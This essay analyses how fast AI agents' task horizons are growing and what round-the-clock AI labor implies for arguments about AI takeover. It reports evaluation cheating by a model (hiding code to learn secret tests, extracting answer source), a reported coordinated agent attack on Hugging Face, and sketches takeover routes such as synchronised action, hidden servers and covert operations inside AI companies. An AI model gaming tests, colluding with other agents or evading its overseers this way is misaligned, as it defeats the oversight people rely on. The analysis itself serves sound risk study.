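Role-playing could still produce something that resembles fatigue. If a model's context reads like the record of an exhausted, badly treated employee, the model might continue it with the careless work such an employee would do. This would be similar to self-conditioning, except that the work would get worse because of the tone of the history rather than its errors. Nobody has shown that this happens. If the researchers kept the drafts from their sessions, they could look for it without running new sessions by having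 graders who do not know the conditions compare the sixth version of a summary with the first.

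## How fast task horizons are growing, and at what reliability

If agents can soon finish most jobs before their work declines, it will matter less whether the decline counts as fatigue. In early 2025, the best agents succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. A year later the figure was at least 16 hours, and by late 2026 it had reportedly reached a working week. Agents succeed 99% of the time only on far shorter tasks, and nobody has measured how long those tasks are.

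### From an hour to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new 50% horizons after enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The first four figures in the table below are from that release, and the later ones come from journalists. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took the Claude Opus 4.6 figure from METR's website. Faster, Please! gives roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a figure for GPT-6 Astra from the news site The Information.

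| Model | Released | 50% horizon | METR's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 16 hours or more | unreliable above 16 hours |
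| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | unknown |

The individual estimates are less certain than the overall rise. GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours on the old tasks and 3.6 hours on the new ones. On the old tasks alone, switching testing software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78.

In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to 12. The first four rows of the table predate the correction. A cut of this size barely changes the growth rate. Going from 4 minutes, a typical horizon in early 2024, to Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours takes 6.3 doublings, while reaching a figure 20 percent lower takes 6.

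METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models' ability to help with AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities kept improving exponentially. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is third-hand and comes from the new set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

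### Seven months, four months or three

Estimates of how long task horizons take to double range from about three months to about seven, mainly because they are based on data starting in different years. METR calculated doubling times for both sets of tasks in January 2026, before the correction.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
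|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Kwa and colleagues published the seven-month figure in 2025. Four months, which several news reports give as METR's original figure, is closer to the newer estimate for models since 2023. The estimate for models since 2019 barely changed with the new tasks, partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

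The new tasks made recent growth look faster because they lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent. METR believes the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. It retested only 14 models and gave no margin of error for the 89-day figure, which is based on the shortest period.

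The later horizons are still consistent with fast growth. Going from one hour in February 2025 to a 40-hour week in September 2026 takes 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months. Faisal reports the same figure, but this is weak confirmation because both numbers come from the same article in The Information. Still, four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time since 2025.

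Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true factor could be between 1.3 and 3. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the published report. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

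### Why the measure is near its ceiling

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, which left little evidence of its limits. METR's estimate of its horizon ranges from 5 to 66 hours, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. That range is too wide to tell whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

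In January METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more, to 31, but most of those times are still estimates. If the estimates are twice as long as they should be, the newest models' time horizons could be about twice as long as they should be too.

Cheating makes the newest results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

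Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40 percent if evaluators count cheating as failure, 57 percent if they exclude those runs, and 70 percent if they count them as successes. The estimated 50% horizon can therefore fall below or above 20 hours, depending on how evaluators treat cheating. Counting it as failure makes sense for an owner who needs honest work, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

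METR has responded partly by testing other kinds of tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) chose five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A time horizon describes such results poorly, because a model that cannot tell which test is worth building may do no better on a shorter version of the task.

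### Half the time and almost always

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objects that success half the time is a low standard. He argues that Mythos Preview came close to exhausting METR's tasks by that standard, but would have plenty of room to improve at 80% and more at 95%. Horizons can be much shorter at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the latter about the same as for older models.

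Mythos Preview did much better at 80% reliability. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at four hours. Its 50% horizon is about four times as long, while Opus 4.5's was nearly 11 times as long as its 80% horizon. A constant hazard predicts a ratio of 3.1, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 6.6. The lower ratio for Mythos Preview might mean that its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer, but it might also reflect the limit of what METR can measure. If k were 0.6, an 80% horizon of four hours would imply a 50% horizon of 26 hours, which METR could not have measured reliably.

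Marcus is right that the famous graph does not cover high reliability, but reliability has improved too. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates and expects the same at higher rates. If so, the horizon at each higher success rate trails the 50% horizon by a fixed number of doublings. Ord calculated in 2025 that, assuming a constant risk of failure per unit of task length and a doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With a doubling every four months, the delay is two years.

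The next table extends this calculation to show how long it would take before an agent could do a 40-hour week's work at each success rate. It starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, roughly where Mythos Preview was in early 2026, and assumes the horizon doubles every four months.

| Success rate | Starting horizon (k = 1) | Wait for 40 hours (k = 1) | Starting horizon (k = 0.6) | Wait for 40 hours (k = 0.6) |
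|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 5 months | 16 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 1 year | 2.4 hours | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.4 years | 42 minutes | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2.5 years | 50 seconds | 3.8 years |

GPT-6 Astra's reported working week came at about the time projected in the top row. For the bottom row, the 99% horizon has to double 7.4 times if k is 1, which would happen by the second half of 2028, or 11.5 times if k is 0.6, which would happen by around the start of 2030.

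These dates depend heavily on how fast horizons double. The waits in the bottom row grow to 4.3 and 6.7 years if the doubling takes seven months, and shrink to 1.8 and 2.8 years if it takes 89 days.

The choice of curve also matters, because the Weibull curve and METR's give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Ord prefers the Weibull only slightly, because it seems more plausible to him a priori. If horizons keep doubling every four months and the curve keeps its shape, even an error that large in today's 99% horizon would change the date when agents reach a given horizon at that reliability by only about 17 months.

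An agent with k = 0.6 that could do a week's work 99% of the time would have a 50% horizon of about 46,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work. It is a big assumption that the same curve would still apply at that length, and no test could confirm it because nobody can time people on tasks that long.

The calculation also assumes that success approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter. If 2 percent of an agent's jobs fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as ambiguous instructions or a broken tool, the agent will never reach 99 percent reliability, however long its 50% horizon becomes. If 15 percent of jobs fail this way, the agent has to complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed on 80 percent overall. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would then be about a ninth of its 50% horizon, instead of a third.

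### Failure moves to longer tasks

Because k has hardly changed in Hamilton's fits, progress has moved the curve outward without changing its shape. With k = 0.6, an agent completes 9 percent of eight-hour tasks if its horizon is one hour, 63 percent if its horizon is 16 hours, and 77 percent if its horizon is 40 hours. But the agent with the 16-hour horizon still completes only 9 percent of 128-hour tasks, which are eight times as long as its horizon.

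Longer horizons can make the decline negligible for an owner whose jobs stay the same length. If the owner never needs more than eight hours of work at a stretch, failures would fall to about 4 percent once the horizon reached 1,000 hours. An owner who assigns longer jobs whenever agents improve would still see success drop at the same fraction of the horizon. The trend alone can't make length stop mattering, because that would require a success curve that levels off at a high rate as jobs get longer.

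Hamilton's analysis covers models only up to Opus 4.5, so it does not show whether the same shape holds for models from late 2026. It also does not explain why horizons are growing. Models may be acquiring skills they lacked, making fewer mistakes or repairing more of them. Agents in Vending-Bench stopped collapsing over the same period, which suggests at least some of the growth comes from agents declining less during a run.

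### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are contrived and that METR based its human times on a small, biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a program scores every task, none requires dealing with other agents, and few involve scarce resources. These objections weaken the claim that an agent can do 16 hours of someone's job more than they weaken the claim that agents have improved quickly.

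Data on actual work inside AI companies can test both claims. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed at research tasks given to them by OpenAI staff, grouped by how long each task would take a person. From March to October, the estimated success rate rises from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

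In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Fitting a Weibull curve to each month's two figures, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 35 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, close to METR's pace. The estimate is rough because each curve has only two points, but it suggests that horizons on real research work are growing quickly from a much lower starting point.

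Naam reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by looking at 80 percent reliability. OpenAI's agents reach it on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. He had found no growth in OpenAI's earlier figures, for January to July. With the data to October he finds some, but far less than METR's trend would predict. He compares these task lengths with horizons inferred from a general index of AI ability, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

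Part of that gap exists because METR's human times come from capable newcomers. Naam accepts that this could explain a difference of up to ten times and argues that the rest reflects how much messier real work is. His comparison is most convincing about current levels. A few persistent causes of failure on short tasks can hold down the 80% horizon, as in the 15 percent example, even while agents improve rapidly on longer tasks.

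Success at OpenAI also depends on the kind of work, more than a single horizon suggests. Agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that required code for running finished models. Mixing these kinds of work flattens the curve. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to pick jobs that suit agents, and understate it if they handed over harder jobs as the models got better.

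According to OpenAI's September report, as described in Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026), more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs help overnight has to wait until a person is available, even though it doesn't tire.

### Hours of work and hours of running

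Because a horizon is measured in human time, an agent with a 16-hour horizon that works five times as fast as a person will either finish or fail a 16-hour task in just over three hours. In 24 hours, it could get through 120 hours of human work.

How much the agent achieves in that time depends on how the work is divided. If the 120 hours form a single task, the task is 7.5 times as long as the agent's horizon, and with k at 0.6 the agent has about a 10 percent chance of success. If the work consists of 120 separate one-hour tasks, the agent should complete about 105 of them. A faster agent reaches the end of its horizon in less clock time, so speed makes continuous work on a single task harder to sustain.

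An agent can also run for a long time on a task that would take a person little work. A training run may last for days, and the agent monitoring it may spend nearly all of that time waiting. If the agent checks the results every hour and each check would take a person two minutes, three days of monitoring amount to less than two and a half hours of human work.

Companies' figures for agent use often count running time. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI defines an agent workday as eight hours of continuous work by an AI. By October, each OpenAI researcher's agents did 5.7 such workdays per day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. That is about 46 hours of running time per day, which is possible because more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. The same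 total could come from four agents running for 11 and a half hours each or 46 agents running for one hour, so it does not show how long any one agent kept going. It also does not measure how long a person would have needed to do the same work.

More running time also brings smaller and smaller gains on some tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's comparison of what agents and people cost on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make the training 1 percent faster. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run and estimated the budget at which each became more expensive than a person for the same improvement. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the other models contributed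 little or nothing. On this task, the agents' early work was worth the money, but paying them to continue was worse value than paying a person. The agents started from a contest entry that had already been through dozens of rounds of improvement, and METR considers the human costs very uncertain.

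## What the risk argument needs from tireless AI labor

If an argument about AI risk depends on the number of agents, it can tolerate a good deal of decline in each of them. The argument that AI could be dangerous without being smarter than the best humans runs roughly as follows:

- Companies could build AI systems about as capable as top human professionals and run them in great numbers.
- Each system could work at all hours with no loss of quality.
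- Their total labor could therefore rival humanity's.
- If the systems turned labor on that scale against humans, the result could be a catastrophe.

Holden Karnofsky's version of the argument, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the blog Cold Takes, relies on the number of AI systems and never mentions sleep. He supposes that AI systems with human-like skills coordinate to overthrow humanity and asks whether they could succeed, leaving aside why they would try.

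Carl Shulman, who came up with the scheme for rested copies of an emulated brain, states the premise about working hours in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He says an AI that ran as efficiently as a brain would not sleep, take time off, or spend most of its career in education, retirement or leisure. At $100 an hour, its 8,760 hours a year would be worth close to a million dollars, while a person working 2,000 hours at that rate earns $200,000. The calculation assumes that every hour is worth as much as the first.

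### How much the extra hours add

Karnofsky starts from the computing needed to create the first human-level system. He assumes that it arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train and needs 10^14 operations per second to run. With as much computing as the training took, its developer could run copies for a total of

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 317 million years. Karnofsky describes this as several hundred million copies running for about a year each, equal in number to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion.

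Karnofsky's comparison counts each copy as one person, but the copies in the calculation run for all 8,760 hours of the year. A human work-year is closer to 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of 40 hours, which *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* uses for a similar conversion. A copy that never stops therefore does the work of about 4.4 people, and 317 million years of running time become 1.4 billion work-years. Karnofsky's argument did not need this factor, because he already found 317 million alarming: the copies could earn money and rent the hardware for many more.

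The table below shows how the total changes under different assumptions. Every row starts from the same 317 million years of running.

| Assumption | Useful work-years | Share of what 5 billion full-time workers could do in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy counts as one person | 317 million | 6% |
| Copies work at all hours | 1.4 billion | 28% |
| All hours, but retries and checks use up half the labor | 690 million | 14% |
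| All hours, but each job takes 20 times the computing | 69 million | 1.4% |
| All hours, but each job takes 100 times the computing | 14 million | 0.3% |

Losing half the labor still leaves more than twice the total Karnofsky relied on. Retries and checks would have to use up 77 percent of the labor to cancel the advantage of working at all hours. In the earlier example of a task split into twelve checked segments, they used up between 16 and 58 percent, depending on how much labor each check took. More hardware could also make up the loss. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, the number of AI chips can double in a year. At that rate, one year's growth would replace the lost half, and just over two years' growth would increase labor by a factor of 4.4, as much as working at all hours does.

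The last two rows are a bigger problem for the argument. Anthropic's harness with a planner and a reviewer cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent given the same request. If every job needed that much help, making agents reliable would use up more labor than people lose by working a normal week instead of around the clock. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a more general case, in which developers improve AI by using more computing on each task instead of training larger models. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same hardware can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might then cost more than human workers, at least for a while.

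Estimates of how many copies could run also differ by much more than a factor of 4.4. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI had enough hardware in the GPT-5 era to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a plausible range from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000. *Counting AGIs* collects other forecasts, including Tom Davidson's 30 million copies of GPT-6 and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" soon after human-level AI arrives.

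The extra hours come more from the hardware than from the agents. If every copy had to stop after eight hours, its owner could give the chips to another copy, and three sets of copies would do as much work in a day as one set that never stopped. People can also cover a post around the clock, with about 4.4 full-time workers. Shulman points out that these workers have to take over from one another, which interferes with relationships and the sharing of knowledge. An agent that needs restarts faces a similar loss.

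### Endurance as part of human-level ability

The quality of an agent's work over a long run matters more to Karnofsky's assumption about ability, which is that the system can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Remote workers can manage a project for months, so this assumption already includes endurance. A system that loses track of its goal after a week does not meet the description, even if 300 million copies of it are running.

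The decline of today's agents is therefore evidence that they fall short of the system Karnofsky describes, but not much evidence about what such a system could do once it existed. He estimated that it would arrive around 2036. If the length of the tasks agents can complete with a 50 percent success rate keeps doubling every four months, it would reach a month of work long before then, though agents might still be less reliable than people expect an experienced colleague to be.

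Agents that fall short could still do a great deal of work on projects that divide into shorter jobs. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million AI workers covers only tasks that AI can already do, and Epoch AI cautions that these workers could not replace 7 million employees. The danger from such a workforce depends on how much of an attack on humanity it could complete in short, separate jobs.

### When more copies make up for failures

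Many copies can compensate for an unreliable agent if they can recognize a success and failures do little harm. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a way to make a program run faster. After 230 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 90 percent, and the failed attempts have wasted only computing time. Some of the work in Karnofsky's scenario is like this. For example, the AI systems look for more efficient ways to use computers, and any improvement they find lets them run more copies.

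More attempts help less if the agents all lack the same skill, as GPT-5 seemed to on some of METR's tasks. Rare successes are also useless if nobody can identify them. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers from a model for each problem in a set of math problems and found that, for many of them, the right answer came up only occasionally. A vote among the copies would usually reject such an answer. A program that checks formal proofs could identify it, but software tests are less thorough and sometimes pass faulty code.

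A check that passes some wrong answers puts a limit on what extra copies can achieve. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes the check. If right attempts always pass, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If an agent succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts and the check accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, only 17 percent of the accepted answers are right. Running more copies of the agent produces more accepted answers but doesn't change that proportion. If the agent succeeds on half its attempts, 95 percent of the answers accepted by the same check are right.

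Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this limit in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write short programs until one passed a small set of tests, then used a larger set to check whether it worked. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each faulty program that passed the small set, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero. The models are old, but the limit applies to any system whose check is imperfect.

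AI systems that planned to take over would often lack a good way to check whether their steps had worked. In Karnofsky's scenario, they need property and servers that are safe from shutdown, and they might recruit human allies to obtain them. They might not learn that a hidden server was unsafe until someone found it, or that an ally was disloyal until the plan depended on him, and running more copies of the AI would not provide that information.

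### When one failure ends the plan

Extra attempts help even less when a failed attempt alerts the people who could stop the next one. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access to them. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The results therefore show what an agent can do with repeated attempts, but not how well it would do with only one.

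Suppose AI systems try a plan repeatedly, one attempt at a time. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting defenders, who then stop all further attempts. The chance that the plan ever succeeds is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 30 percent and failures go unnoticed, the plan eventually succeeds. If half of the failures alert the defenders, the plan's chance of success falls to 46 percent, and if every failure does, it falls to 30 percent. A harder plan, with p at 3 percent, has a 6 percent chance of success when half of the failures alert the defenders. The number of copies does not appear in the formula because copies that never get a turn do not affect the result.

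The systems could avoid this limit by all acting at once, before defenders could respond to any single failure. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes cases where one AI agent could take over alone from cases where a set of agents could do so only by coordinating. Karnofsky's argument belongs to the second kind, since his systems are no more capable than people and depend on numbers. He compares them to revolutionaries, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they can act together with a real chance of winning.

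Waiting for that moment would require the coherence that agents have tended to lose. Summer Yue's email agent, by her account, lost an instruction to wait. Each copy would have to remember the plan for months or years while doing other work, without acting on it. If one copy in a million forgot and acted early, 317 million copies would produce about 300 premature attempts. More copies supply more labor, but they also make secrecy harder to keep.

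However, a group of agents can write down a year-long plan, divide it into short jobs and pass it on, so no single agent has to remember it for the whole year. The agents that ported Bun worked this way, using guides and lists of errors. But a person corrected their process, and agents conspiring together would have to correct their own. The conspirators' notes would also be evidence if anyone found them.

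Premature attempts ruin a plan only if people respond to them. Karnofsky expects that some AI systems will be caught causing trouble and that the world won't give up AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that society is ready to make full use of one. The formula treats an alarm that nobody acts on as no alarm, so d can be low even when failures are easy to see.

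Defenders could use tireless software too. A monitoring program can watch as well at night as during the day, which removes much of the advantage an attacker would gain from working while people sleep. Karnofsky argues that such a balance of power would not help if the AI systems on both sides coordinated against humans. His conclusion therefore depends much more on that coordination than on either side's ability to work without rest.

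### Harm without a coherent plan

An agent that loses coherence is less likely to carry out a long conspiracy, but it can still do harm. For example, it may forget a prohibition and cause the kind of accident that Hägele and colleagues expect from advanced AI. With enough agents, such accidents would be common even if each agent rarely had one. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would do 56 million hours of work in an eight-hour day, so one serious mistake per million hours would mean 56 a day.

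OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a long-running model after it took unwanted actions, and that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. OpenAI says that training the model to remember instructions better also kept it within its limits for longer. In this respect, an agent that keeps performing well over a long run is safer than one that declines.

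Persistence can be dangerous because an agent that doesn't tire may keep trying after a person would have given up. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack partly to agents that rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and describes the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

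The incident weakens the idea that incoherence will protect people from AI systems acting together. The agents got in one another's way, and some refused to take part, yet the group still did serious damage. Their early misbehavior did not get them stopped either, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. Still, the agents were trying to get better scores on a test, and an attack on one company's systems is far from the defeat of humanity that Karnofsky has in mind.

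Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She stresses that the agents made little effort to hide from people. But she thinks more capable agents may soon be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit later models to it and gradually gain control of the company's work. One reader replied that most of the ways AI could then overpower humanity would not be available within six months. Another took Cotra to mean that only the hidden operation was that close.

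Cotra also notes that the agents' joint projects outlasted the individual agents. Likewise, no agent in the takeover she describes would have to keep going for months, provided that each one passed the project on before its run ended and that nobody at the company found the project and shut it down.
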